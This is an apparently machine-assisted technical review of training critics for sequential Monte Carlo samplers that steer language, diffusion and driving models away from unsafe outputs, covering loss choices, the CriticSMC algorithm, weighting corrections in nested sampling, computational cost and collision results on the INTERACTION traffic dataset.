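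For cars approaching a stationary truck, braking should have 37 times the weight of driving on. If 2% of the generator's cars have begun to brake, about 43% of the target's cars have. An untrained critic gives every car the same score, so 43% of the positives brake but only 2% of the negatives do. Training raises the score of braking until 43% of the negatives brake too, which happens when the weight of braking relative to driving on reaches 37.

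The difficult part is getting positives. If the target accepts a reasonable share of the generator's outputs, rejection sampling gives exact positives, and truncating them gives partial ones. For rarer targets, Zhao and colleagues generate a batch of complete outputs by importance sampling or sequential Monte Carlo, weight each by its true final score, and reuse that weight for all its truncated versions. The negatives also need approximate sampling, but their weights come from the critic.

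These approximations get worse as the target gets rarer. In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) measured how often rejection sampling would accept a small model's stories when the target favours toxic ones. The acceptance rate was 0.99% when they weighted stories by the probability of toxicity, and 0.06% when they raised that probability to the tenth power. At the lower rate, a batch of a hundred stories usually contains no good positive example.

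To remedy this, they train a copy of the generator on the sampler's output, retrain the critic for that copy, and repeat. The weights are still computed relative to the original generator, so the target stays the same. The KL divergence from the target to the critic-guided model fell from 7.97 to 7.03 nats after one round and only to 7.02 after a second, which is still a large gap.

SIXO, from Lawson and colleagues in 2022, also compares two populations but uses a classifier. It maximises

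$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\ln s(\ln\psi(x_{1:t}))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\ln\big(1-s(\ln\psi(x_{1:t}))\big)\big],\qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The classifier is trained to distinguish partial outputs of the target from those of the generator. The optimal classifier gives the ratio of a partial output's probability under the target to its probability under the generator, which equals the ideal critic up to a constant factor. In the truck example, this ratio is about 21 for a braking car and 0.58 for one that drives on, which again differ by a factor of 37. SIXO also needs positive examples, but its negatives are ordinary samples from the generator.

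Both methods work less well when the generator is already fairly safe. At an unsafe rate of 2.5%, the target and the generator are almost the same distribution, so the training signal depends on the few unsafe runs that are missing from the target. Positives are plentiful, but a random batch of 256 generator samples contains only about six unsafe runs.

### Which loss gives the better critic

Zhao and colleagues compared four losses on three text tasks. In the first, TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters, generated toxic stories. In the second, GPT-2 Medium generated one-star reviews. In the third, infilling, a model wrote fifteen tokens to lead into ten given ones.

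They tested the critic without resampling by drawing each token with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the critic's score. They then estimated the KL divergence between the resulting distribution $q$ and the target $\sigma$ in both directions, by bounding the target's normalising constant. Lower is better for both numbers in each cell. The first is $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\sigma)$, which is high if the model generates texts that are rare under the target. The second is $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\|q)$, which is high if the model misses texts that are common under the target.

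| Loss | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |

Contrastive learning did best on the first two tasks, and SIXO did best on infilling. Exact positives are available for infilling because one can generate a 25-token text and treat the last ten tokens as given. The contrastive loss had the same positives but still had to approximate its negatives.

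Fine-tuning the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, is another way to approach these targets. On toxic stories, it reached 0.98 in the first direction, better than any of the critics, and 1.32 in the second, worse than the contrastive critic.

The comparison dates from 2024 and used small, even older models. Its toxicity task also looks for rare toxic text, whereas a safety application would suppress it. This may hurt FUDGE in particular, because most of its training labels on that task are close to zero, while a safety critic for the same model would train mostly on safe endings. The ranking could therefore change when the aim is to avoid toxic text.

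Newer work supports the contrastive approach on larger models. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* adapts it to diffusion models for text, DNA and proteins, including LLaDA, a language model with 8 billion parameters. With equal training time, the contrastive critic gave higher rewards on all four tasks than a critic trained to predict $e^{r}$ by regression on samples from the unchanged generator. It also did better on a second scoring model that was not used in training or selection, so the higher rewards didn't come only from flaws in the first scoring model.

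The paper attributes the difference partly to where the training samples come from. Regression on ordinary samples trains the critic mostly on outputs that the target would rarely contain. With diffusion, a single hard-to-obtain positive can also be used for many updates, because adding noise to a finished sample gives partial samples at any noise level.

The paper states two limitations that matter for safety work. Its positive examples can be poor when rewards are sparse or noisy, and it leaves yes-or-no rewards to future work, although most safety labels are yes-or-no.

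The size of the critic also matters because it scores every particle repeatedly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that using a separate critic to choose tokens requires two forward passes, one through each network. The discrete-diffusion critic is instead a small extra output on the generator's network and adds at most about 5% to the computation in a pass. Kim and colleagues also used a small critic to save time, but found that small critics perform poorly when the target is rare.

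### Scoring a predicted ending

For images and other continuous data, a diffusion model offers a shortcut that needs no critic training. At each step the network can estimate the average of all the clean samples that could lie behind the current noisy one, using a result known as Tweedie's formula. The sampler applies an existing safety score to this average:

$$V^*(x_t)=\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)}\mid x_t\big]\;\approx\; r\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]\big)$$

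Here $x_t$ is the noisy sample and $x_0$ is the finished one. The shortcut replaces the log-mean-exp of the scores with their mean, then replaces that mean with the score of the mean sample, and both replacements can introduce error.

Suppose a diffusion model is generating a path around an obstacle, and a particle is equally likely to end up passing 2 metres to the left or 2 metres to the right. Both outcomes are safe, but their average goes straight through the obstacle. Scoring the average path therefore gives the particle the full collision penalty, and resampling will probably drop it. Scoring the average can also make an unsafe particle look safe. If there is a pedestrian on each side and every possible path hits one of them, the average path runs between them and gets no penalty.

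The errors are worst early in generation, when many endings are still possible. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) tested the predictions on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and found them accurate near the end of generation but "essentially random" at high noise levels. But a critic would help most early on, because the particles can still take different routes.

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* reduces the problem by allowing for uncertainty around the predicted ending and gradually introducing the score as the prediction improves. But a single normal distribution still can't represent two separate paths. In the example, a normal distribution centred on the average with a standard deviation of 2 metres would put about 38% of its probability on an obstacle 2 metres wide, although the true risk is zero.

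Sampling a few possible endings and scoring each one handles this case correctly. In a two-dimensional test in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), steering with two or four sampled endings matched the target better than two methods based on the average, one of which was a sequential Monte Carlo sampler with 4,096 particles. That paper trains a model to produce such endings with little computation. Without such a model, each ending takes extra computation, which is the main argument for training a critic.

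### Critics for agents

Language-model agents act over many steps, through web pages or other tools, and many of the strongest models are available only through interfaces that hide their probabilities. The regression method of Hwang and colleagues still works for such agents because it needs only recorded runs and their rewards. They fine-tuned small open models as critics and used them to steer 15 parallel runs of a larger agent.

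Training the critic improved scores on a crafting game with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. The average score was 0.85 with the trained critic, compared with 0.77 when an untrained model was prompted to judge the partial runs and 0.73 for best-of-15. A critic trained on runs from a cheaper agent reached 0.79. These scores measure success at the task, so they are weak evidence of how well such a critic would predict harm.

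With GPT-5.1 on the same game, however, the trained critic lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.79. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the stronger agent's runs were too similar for the critic to learn much from them. Their filtering may have made this worse, because they generated eight runs for each task and kept only the best one. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 69% of single runs, so at least one of eight runs would almost always succeed, unless some tasks are far harder than others. The training data may therefore have contained very few failures. If a safety critic's training data were filtered this way, it would contain very few accidents.

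de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement*, point out another failure in planning with learned values. When rewards are sparse and the critic is inaccurate, the weights can become almost equal, and resampling no longer separates particles stuck in a dead end from the others. They also use the critic to choose actions, which reduces variance but lets its errors bias the search. To contain this, they limit how far the critic can move the choice of actions away from the existing policy.

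### Choosing a loss

The FUDGE loss is a sensible place to start when safety labels are yes-or-no and the generator is usually safe, despite its poor results in the toxicity comparison. It is simple, and it trains the critic on both safe and unsafe runs to output a probability that can be compared with observed outcomes. The training data should include many continuations from just before accidents, with the failures left in.

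Soft Q-learning suits long runs in a simulator, especially if penalties can occur at any step. It can learn from individual steps without waiting for complete runs, and it worked with image inputs in the driving experiments. But it needs many sampled next actions per state, and it should keep the log-mean-exp rather than replace it with a maximum.

The contrastive loss has the best evidence when acceptable outputs are rare and the score is graded. If fewer than about one in a thousand of the generator's outputs are acceptable, finding positives becomes the main problem, and training an intermediate generator first may be necessary. SIXO is worth trying when exact samples from the target are available.

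If the agent is accessible only through an interface, the practical way to train the critic is regression on finished runs. When penalties are large, the critic should predict the probability of an accident or the average of $e^{r}$, because using the mean reward would penalize moderate risks far too heavily. For continuous diffusion models, scoring the predicted ending works well enough late in generation. Earlier steps need a trained critic or several sampled endings if very different outcomes are still possible.

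## Running the sampler: score, select, correct

A sampler can apply a trained critic at several points in its loop. The choice affects how many possible next steps the sampler can practically consider and whether it can later correct the critic's mistakes. This section starts with CriticSMC, the driving version, because the versions for text and diffusion follow the same logic.

### The algorithm line by line

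Lioutas and colleagues run $N$ particles and draw $K$ candidate steps, which they call putative action particles, for each. Below, $s$ is a traffic situation and $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's log-scale score for taking action $a$ in that situation.

1. Start all $N$ particles in the same scene, each with weight $\bar w = 1/N$.
2. For each particle $n$, draw $K$ actions $a^{n,1},\dots,a^{n,K}$ from the generator.
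3. Score every action and give it the weight $\hat w^{n,k}=\frac{1}{K}\,\bar w^{n}\,e^{Q(s^n,a^{n,k})}$.
4. Add up all $N\times K$ weights to get $W$.
5. Draw $N$ of the $N\times K$ actions, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.
6. Run the simulator once for each action drawn, which gives the next state and the reward $r$.
7. Give each new particle the weight $\bar w=\frac{W}{N}\,e^{r-Q}$, using the $r$ and $Q$ of its own action.
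8. Go back to line 2 until the run is complete, then pick the output from the finished particles in proportion to their weights.

Line 5 is the resampling step. Line 7 is the correction, which divides the critic's score back out and multiplies in the reward the simulator returned. An easy mistake in line 8 is to pick a finished particle uniformly at random, which would ignore the last correction and leave the final output dependent on the critic's last score.

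### Three places for the critic

Lioutas and colleagues compare their loop with two older ones. The first uses only the reward. The second, Piche and colleagues' planner, adds a value function after the simulator has computed the next state $s'$.

| | Reward only | Critic after the simulator | CriticSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw an action | yes | yes | yes |
| Simulate before selection | yes | yes | no |
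| Weight used for selection | $\bar w\,e^{r}$ | $\bar w\,e^{r+V(s')}$ | $\bar w\,e^{Q(s,a)}$ |
| Simulate after selection | no | no | yes, survivors only |
| Weight carried forward, up to a common factor | $1$ | $e^{-V(s')}$ | $e^{r-Q(s,a)}$ |

$V(s')$ is the log-mean-exp of the critic's scores over the generator's next actions. When the simulator is deterministic and the critic is exact, the soft Bellman recursion gives $Q(s,a)=r+V(s')$, so the second and third columns give identical selection weights. Moving the critic forward therefore doesn't make selection better informed, but it does allow selection without the next state.

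That means extra candidates add little computation. In the driving tests, CriticSMC used 5 particles with 128 candidates each, so it scored 640 actions at every step but simulated only 5. Over the thirty predicted steps, this comes to 150 simulator steps, compared with 19,200 if it had scored the same candidates after simulating them.

Scoring adds little running time because the critic, like the generator, processes the scene only once per particle. Lioutas and colleagues found that all their methods had running times of the same order of magnitude.

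The extra candidates help when safe actions are rare. If only 2% of the generator's draws brake hard enough, 128 candidates include at least one such action about 92% of the time, though the critic still has to rank it above the unsafe ones.

### One step by hand

Suppose two cars have equal weights and three candidate actions each. The unsafe outcome is a collision and the condition is hard, so $e^{Q}$ is the predicted chance of avoiding a collision until the end of the run. The critic predicts 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 for the first car's actions, and 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 for the second car's.

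The scores add up to 0.75 for the first car and 2.65 for the second, or 3.40 in all. Each survivor therefore comes from the first car with probability $0.75/3.40$, about 22%, and from the second with probability 78%. With two independent draws, the chance that both survivors come from the second car is $0.78^2$, or about 61%.

Even then, the two survivors are identical only if the sampler draws the same action twice, which happens in about a third of those cases. In the rest, the cars share their past but take different actions from this step on. With only one candidate per car, they could not separate until the next step.

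Suppose the draws happen to select the first car's 0.60 action and the second car's 0.95 action, and neither causes an immediate collision. The reward is then 0, and $W=3.40/6$, about 0.567. The corrected weights are

$$\frac{0.567}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{0.60}\approx 0.472 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.567}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{0.95}\approx 0.298$$

or 61% and 39% after scaling. The riskier car now has the larger weight, which looks wrong until the next scoring step. If the critic is accurate, the first car's next candidates will have an average score of 0.60 and the second car's an average of 0.95. Multiplying gives $0.472\times0.60 = 0.298\times0.95 = 0.283$, so the cars are equal again. Selection has already accounted for the difference in risk, and the correction prevents the sampler from counting it a second time.

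If the critic was wrong about the first car and that car's next candidates score 0.95 on average, its combined weight becomes $0.472\times0.95$, or 0.449, against 0.283 for the other car. The first car then gets 61% of the next draws, which makes up for its low chance of surviving the first selection.

The corrected weights alone are a poor basis for selection. A program that resampled immediately after line 7 would choose the riskier car 61% of the time, so resampling should follow a new scoring step.

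### Why the target survives a bad critic

Over a complete run, each critic score enters the weight once and leaves it once:

$$e^{Q_1}\cdot e^{r_1-Q_1}\cdot e^{Q_2}\cdot e^{r_2-Q_2}\cdots e^{Q_T}\cdot e^{r_T-Q_T}=e^{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T}$$

Only the rewards remain, so the critic's scores do not change the sampler's target. The method of inserting a score before resampling and removing it afterwards comes from a 2015 paper by Stuhlmüller and colleagues, who called such scores heuristic factors. Lioutas and colleagues note that heuristic factors do not change the result in the limit of many particles, but can greatly improve it with few.

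The guarantee applies to averages over the sampler's possible draws. In the example, the sampler selects the first car's 0.05 action in only about 1.5% of draws. If that action was perfectly safe, a surviving copy carries 19 times the weight of a survivor with a score of 0.95, which compensates for the times the sampler dropped it. But a user with two or five particles will usually see a population without that action, and the correction can't restore a particle that resampling has deleted.

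Large errors in the critic therefore make the weights uneven. The critic doesn't have to be exact, but it should not give near-zero scores to actions that are often safe. Scores that are too high do less damage at the selection stage, because the particle survives and later scores or an actual collision can lower its weight.

The factor $W$ in line 7 is the same for every particle, so it doesn't affect selection. It is a running estimate of the target's normalising constant. For a hard condition, this constant is the probability that the generator, run alone from the starting scene, would end safely. In the worked step, $W$ is 0.567, the average predicted safety of the six candidates. Zhao and colleagues show that, for text, the final estimate is unbiased whichever critic guides the sampling.

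### More candidates or more particles

In the toy environment with the barrier, Lioutas and colleagues varied the number of particles and the number of candidates across 500 random starting positions. The table gives the share of runs with an infraction.

| | 1 particle | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, 1 candidate | 77.4% | 48.8% | 38.3% | 28.8% | 18.3% |
| Critic, 1 candidate | 77.4% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 7.2% |
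| Reward only, 1,024 candidates | 77.2% | 41.5% | 28.1% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Critic, 1,024 candidates | 9.4% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

With one particle and one candidate, there is only one option to select, so the rate stays at 77.4% even with the critic. Increasing the number of candidates to 1,024 without the critic barely changes it. Using the critic with one particle and 1,024 candidates lowers the rate to 9.4%. This is close to the 7.2% reached using the critic with 50 particles and one candidate each, but requires simulating only one trajectory instead of fifty. Using the critic with five particles and 1,024 candidates gives a lower rate than either setup.

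Using 50 particles and 1,024 candidates gives the lowest rate, 0.8%, which is four failures in 500 if each starting position had one run. In a separate comparison in the same paper, with six runs from each of 500 starting positions, the same settings gave 2%, and the planner of Piche and colleagues with 50 particles gave 14%. The differences among the last few entries in the bottom row are therefore too small to interpret, but the difference between 77% and 9% is large enough.

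The toy agent's action is a two-dimensional movement, and 1,024 draws cover that space densely. The driving action also has two dimensions. For a robot arm with many joints, random draws would cover the space much more thinly. Lioutas and colleagues suggest using a learned policy as the proposal in such cases, provided one can compute the generator's probabilities.

### A single particle has no correction

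The 9.4% result depends entirely on the critic. With $N=1$, line 7 still calculates a weight, but normalizing it always gives 1 because there are no other particles. The sampler chooses one candidate with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, carries it out, and can't return to the others.

With an ideal critic and unlimited candidates, choosing each action in proportion to $\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $\pi$ is the generator's policy, would produce exact draws from the target. In practice, the critic's errors and the limited set of candidates affect every step, and the errors can accumulate.

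In the toy results, using 50 particles instead of one reduced the failure rate from 9.4% to 0.8%. This suggests that most of the single particle's failures were avoidable and that very few starting positions made failure inevitable.

The single-particle form is useful when there is no simulator, because it scores the actions available now and executes one of them. The other two placements in the comparison need the next state before they can select, so they can't be used this way. Lioutas and colleagues used the single-particle form to control a simulated car directly, and it reduced collisions there too. Anyone reporting such a result as sequential Monte Carlo should say that it used one particle, because the guarantee that the target does not depend on the critic means little with only one.

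### Scoring every next token

A language model has a finite vocabulary and computes a probability for every token in it. The sampler can therefore score all possible next tokens instead of a random subset. Zhao and colleagues use the proposal

$$q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})=\frac{p_0(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\sum_{x'_t}p_0(x'_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t-1},x'_t)}$$

where $p_0$ is the generator and $\psi_t$ is the critic on the plain scale, so $\psi=e^{Q}$. They prove that, for a given critic, no other proposal gives a lower variance in the weights of a single step.

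Suppose the generator gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic predicts safe endings with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. Multiplying each token's two probabilities gives 0.10, 0.27 and 0.19, which add up to 0.56. Dividing by that total, the proposal draws the tokens with probabilities of about 18%, 48% and 34%, so the most likely token under the generator is now the least likely.

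The weight is then

$$w_t=\frac{\sum_{x_t}p_0(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})}$$

and is the same whichever token the sampler draws. In the example, it is 0.56 divided by the critic's previous score. If that score was also 0.56, the critic is consistent from one step to the next and the weight is 1. If it was 0.8, the weight is 0.7, because the text's prospects are worse than the earlier score implied.

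The last token needs separate treatment because the true safety factor $\phi$ usually comes from a classifier that reads the whole text, and running it for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Zhao and colleagues instead draw the last token using the critic's approximation $\psi_T$, run the classifier only on the resulting text, and multiply the weight by $\phi/\psi_T$. This is the correction in line 7, applied to text.

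Using the critic in the proposal usually requires fewer particles but more access to the models. The generator's probabilities must be available, and the critic has to score the whole vocabulary in one pass. A driving policy that can only produce samples doesn't meet the first condition, which is why CriticSMC draws its candidates from the generator. Zhao and colleagues also ran their sampler with the generator as the proposal and found that it could approximate the target closely, but they warn that this may take many particles.

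### Nested sampling

Diffusion models for text fall between these two cases. One step can change many positions at once, so the number of possible next states is the vocabulary size raised to the length of the text, which is too many to sum over. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* replaces the sum with a small random sample for each particle.

Diffusion steps count down, so a parent $x_t$ produces a cleaner child $x_{t-1}$. For each parent, the sampler draws $M$ candidates from the generator and computes

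$$v^{(j)}=\frac{\psi_{t-1}\big(x_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}{\psi_t(x_t)},\qquad \hat\nu=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}v^{(j)}$$

The sampler picks one candidate with probability proportional to $v^{(j)}$ and gives the particle the weight $\hat\nu$, an average that estimates the sum Zhao and colleagues compute exactly. With $M=1$, the method reduces to ordinary sequential Monte Carlo with the generator as the proposal.

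In this basic form, the sampler picks one candidate for each particle before resampling, so the resampled copies are exact duplicates. The fully adapted form draws and scores candidates for every parent, resamples the parents in proportion to their old weight times $\hat\nu$, and only then picks a candidate for each copy. Copies of the same parent can therefore take different candidates.

CriticSMC already selects this way. Drawing one action from the pool of $N\times K$ is equivalent to drawing a parent in proportion to its total, then one of that parent's candidates. In the two-car example, the sampler picks the second car with probability 78%, then one of its three actions with probabilities of 34%, 36% and 30%. The two papers have the same selection rule for different generators, but CriticSMC also saves simulator steps, which a text model doesn't have.

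The benefit of more candidates levels off. In a test that steered a small model towards toxic text with eight particles, increasing $M$ from 1 to 8 raised the fully adapted sampler's toxicity rate from 0.54 to 0.68, but increasing it to 32 raised the rate only to 0.71. Doubling the particles from four to eight, with eight candidates each, had a larger effect, raising the rate from 0.40 to 0.68. In the toy environment, adding candidates at first helped more than adding particles. One likely reason is that the toy critic was trained to judge actions, whereas the text sampler's scores were noisy predictions of the finished text.

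### The missing denominator

The same paper corrects an earlier algorithm, presented as "nested SMC" in a 2025 tutorial on diffusion models by Uehara and colleagues. The algorithm's weights include $\psi_{t-1}$ of the candidate but are not divided by $\psi_t$ of the parent. Omitting this division is harmless when the sampler chooses among candidates of the same parent, since they all share the same denominator, but it matters when the sampler compares candidates of different parents.

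Suppose two half-finished texts are equally common under the generator, and their scores are 0.9 and 0.3. The target should contain them in a ratio of three to one, so the first resampling step gives the first text 75% of the population on average. If the next few denoising steps don't change the scores, the correct weights are $0.9/0.9$ and $0.3/0.3$. Both equal 1, so the shares don't change.

Without the denominator, the second step multiplies by 0.9 and 0.3 again. The first text's share rises to 90%, then to 96% and 99% over the next two steps. The second text, which should make up a quarter of the population, almost disappears even though there is no new evidence. Adding particles doesn't help because the rule targets the wrong distribution. According to the paper, this bias persists even with infinitely many particles.

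Correct weighting made a large practical difference in the toxicity experiment. With eight particles, eight candidates and four predicted endings per score, the correctly weighted nested sampler reached a toxicity rate of 0.70, while the biased version, which omits the denominator, reached 0.20. With four candidates, the rates were 0.70 and 0.03. In that setting, the biased version also got worse with more particles, falling from 0.13 with four to 0.03 with eight.

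Counting a high score more than once produces fewer high-scoring texts, presumably because the population fills up with copies of whatever scored well early on, when a mostly masked text reveals little about the finished one. The paper reports that the expected reward increased during generation with the correct weights but not with the biased ones.

A user can check an implementation for this error with a critic that returns the same score for unchanged content. If the population keeps shifting towards higher-scoring particles over repeated steps, the weight is missing the parent's score.

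### Selecting within each sample

Apart from the single-particle form, all the methods so far compare particles with each other. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SVDD, which avoids this. At every denoising step, SVDD draws $M$ candidates for each sample and keeps one with probability proportional to $e^{v/\alpha}$, where $v$ is the critic's score and $\alpha$ is the temperature. It never copies one sample over another, so running it for a batch of images is like running single-particle CriticSMC once for each image.

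The samples can therefore run on separate machines without exchanging anything, and a batch of one works as well as a batch of sixty. Li and colleagues also report much more varied images than population-wide resampling produces. But a sample that has reached a dead end stays there, since no better sample can replace it.

In the two-car example, each car would keep one of its own actions. Half of the resulting population would come from the first car, compared with 22% under the target. The average predicted chance of staying safe would be 69%, compared with 80% when selecting from the common pool and 57% when drawing actions from the generator without selection.

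By default, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0, so the sampler always keeps the candidate with the highest score. The two cars would then keep their 0.60 and 0.95 actions, with an average of 78%. This recovers most of the difference, but the method becomes a greedy search for high scores and no longer samples from the target. Any candidate the critic overrates will be selected whenever it appears. If a driving critic scores slow driving slightly higher, the sampler would choose the slower option at every step.

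Using predicted endings as the scores, SVDD reached a higher median reward than sequential Monte Carlo on all ten image, molecule and DNA or RNA tasks in its main comparison. Greedy selection favors the highest-scoring samples, and those tasks reward samples for scoring as high as possible, so the results provide little evidence about how well SVDD would reduce a rare accident while leaving everything else unchanged.

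### When to resample

CriticSMC resamples at every step, as did the nested sampler at each of its 50 denoising steps. A sampler can instead wait until the effective sample size falls below a threshold. In that case, according to Zhao and colleagues, each particle's weight is the product of all its step weights since the last resampling. These products replace the single-step weights in both the next resampling and the final choice of output.

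If the sampler delays resampling when each particle has several candidates, it must still choose one candidate per particle. It chooses from that particle's own candidates and multiplies the particle's weight by their average weight, as in basic nested sampling. In the two-car example, this multiplies the first car's weight by 0.25 and the second car's by 0.88. The effective sample size is then about 1.5 out of 2, so the sampler could reasonably keep both cars for now.

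The effective sample size should come from weights that include the latest critic score. After the correction in line 7, the weights temporarily favour particles that scored badly, so an effective sample size calculated then would be misleading.

Some designs omit resampling. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) runs many search paths in parallel for board games and control tasks, and keeps them independent because resampling requires communication and can make the paths less diverse. It merges paths that end in the same position into one particle with their combined weight. Merging preserves the weighted average and stops duplicates from inflating the effective sample size, but it saves no evaluations because it happens after the positions have been evaluated.

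Merging also works for texts that happen to be identical, as long as the critic gives them the same score. However, three copies of a text could each be continued differently, so a sampler that merges them should draw three times as many continuations from the merged particle. Otherwise it loses some of the exploration the copies would have provided.

### What each step costs

The table gives the number of main calls in one generation step for $N$ particles or samples with $K$ candidates each. The nested papers use $M$ instead of $K$.

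| Method | Passes through the generator | Critic scores | Simulator steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | $N$ | none | $N$ |
| Critic after the simulator, $K$ candidates | $N$ | $N\times K$ | $N\times K$ |
| CriticSMC | $N$ | $N\times K$ | $N$ |
| Scoring every next token | $N$ | $N$ passes, each covering the vocabulary | none |
| Nested sampling, trained critic | $N$ | $N\times K$ | none |
| SVDD, trained critic | $N$ | $N\times K$ | none |

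The last two rows change if the sampler has no trained critic and scores predicted endings instead. A diffusion model generally needs a new pass through the network to predict each candidate's ending, so the total is about $N\times K$ generator passes. Li and colleagues therefore estimate that SVDD takes about $K$ times as long as ordinary generation, or about $K$ times the memory if the candidates run in parallel. They recommend 5 to 20 candidates.

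The nested-sampling paper compares its methods at an equal number of generator passes. It counts $N$ passes per step for each particle method, because all the candidates of a parent come from one set of predicted probabilities. This count excludes scoring. With eight particles, eight candidates per particle and four predicted endings per candidate, a step can require 256 calls to the toxicity classifier, compared with 32 for ordinary sequential Monte Carlo.

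The paper treats these calls as requiring little computation compared with a pass through the diffusion model. This may not hold in its experiment, where the classifier is a RoBERTa language model and the diffusion model has only 12 transformer blocks. The nested sampler's advantage at equal generator passes could shrink or disappear at equal total computation. A comparison meant to guide how much computation to use should report running time alongside the number of particles.

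In driving, simulating a step and processing its images takes much more computation than scoring another action. It therefore makes sense to add candidates first, until safe actions reliably appear among them, and then add particles to guard against the critic's mistakes. When every candidate needs its own pass through a large network, an extra candidate takes about as much computation as an extra particle. In that case, the toxicity results support adding particles once there are about eight candidates.

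## Collision rates in driving and robot planning

Lioutas and colleagues tested CriticSMC in the toy environment with the barrier and in a simulator built from recorded traffic. The toy generator usually fails, so that test mainly measures whether the method can find rare safe paths. The driving generator is already fairly safe, so how much the method changes ordinary behaviour also matters there.

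### The toy world

The toy generator heads for the goal with no information about the barrier, its gates or the agents chasing it. In the main comparison, it failed in 84% of runs, compared with 78% for rejection sampling, 14% for the planner of Piche and colleagues and 2% for CriticSMC.

CriticSMC and the older planner both used 50 particles, but CriticSMC considered 1,024 candidate actions per particle, so it scored 51,200 actions at every step while the older planner scored 50. The extra candidates probably explain much of CriticSMC's lead, since it failed in 7.2% of runs in the ablation with one candidate per particle, although the generator alone also failed less often in that experiment.

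### The driving set-up

Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) recorded the traffic for *INTERACTION Dataset*, using drones and traffic cameras at busy junctions in several countries. They often recorded at rush hour to capture drivers negotiating with each other. Lioutas and colleagues used four locations: an urban merge in Germany where cars from two lanes take turns, an all-way-stop intersection in the United States, a very busy seven-way American roundabout, and a German roundabout.

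The generator is ITRA, which Ścibior, Lioutas and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Imagining The Road Ahead*. At each step, the simulator draws a bird's-eye image of the 100 by 100 metre area around the car. A recurrent neural network combines this image with its memory of earlier steps and two new random numbers, and outputs an acceleration and a steering angle. A simple model of vehicle motion then computes the car's new position.

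The critic uses the same type of image network as the generator and has to estimate speeds from the difference between its two input images. Neither network was trained on the test scenes.

In each test, the generator receives one second of recorded motion and generates the next three seconds. CriticSMC used 5 particles with 128 candidates per particle. The planner of Piche and colleagues also used 5 particles, and rejection sampling had at most five tries. Lioutas and colleagues had to adapt the Piche planner, which originally learned its own policy. In their version, the fixed generator proposes the actions and soft Q-values supply the value function.

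Besides collisions, they report two measures that Ścibior and colleagues define. For one vehicle and six sampled trajectories, these are

$$\mathrm{ADE}_6=\min_{k}\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t^{k}-x_t\rVert^2},\qquad \mathrm{MFD}_6=\max_{k,l}\lVert x_T^{k}-x_T^{l}\rVert$$

where $x_t^k$ is the position at step $t$ in sample $k$ and $x_t$ is the recorded position. The displacement error (ADE) is low if at least one of the six samples stays close to what the human driver did. The maximum final distance (MFD) is the distance between the two samples that end furthest apart.

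### Results at four locations

| Location | Method | Collision rate | Displacement error (m) | MFD (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Generator | 2.52% | 0.302 | 2.20 |
| | Rejection sampling | 1.76% | 0.307 | 2.36 |
| | Piche and colleagues | 2.19% | 0.482 | 2.34 |
| | CriticSMC | 1.03% | 0.345 | 2.20 |
| Intersection | Generator | 0.87% | 0.397 | 3.14 |
| | Rejection sampling | 0.22% | 0.391 | 3.21 |
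| | Piche and colleagues | 0.35% | 0.462 | 2.85 |
| | CriticSMC | 0.09% | 0.448 | 2.87 |
| US roundabout | Generator | 0.58% | 0.408 | 3.10 |
| | Rejection sampling | 0.13% | 0.405 | 3.02 |
| | Piche and colleagues | 0.17% | 0.481 | 3.01 |
| | CriticSMC | 0.07% | 0.444 | 2.97 |
| German roundabout | Generator | 0.58% | 0.439 | 3.55 |
| | Rejection sampling | 0.22% | 0.429 | 3.50 |
| | Piche and colleagues | 0.34% | 0.570 | 3.28 |
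| | CriticSMC | 0.08% | 0.445 | 3.42 |

CriticSMC had the lowest collision rate at all four locations. It removed 59% of the generator's collisions at the merge and between 86% and 90% at the other three. The displacement error rose by 1% at the German roundabout and by 9% to 14% elsewhere. MFD fell by about 8% at the intersection, by about 4% at the roundabouts, and hardly at all at the merge.

The rise in displacement error is small in absolute terms, at most 5 centimetres, but the target distribution doesn't explain it. Conditioning on safety removes only one run in forty at the merge and fewer elsewhere, and the recorded human drivers were almost always safe. Rejection sampling, which has the same kind of target, raised the error by 2% at the merge and slightly lowered it at the other locations. CriticSMC therefore seems to change behaviour in scenes where no collision was likely. Errors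 in the critic are a plausible cause, since five particles can do little to correct them.

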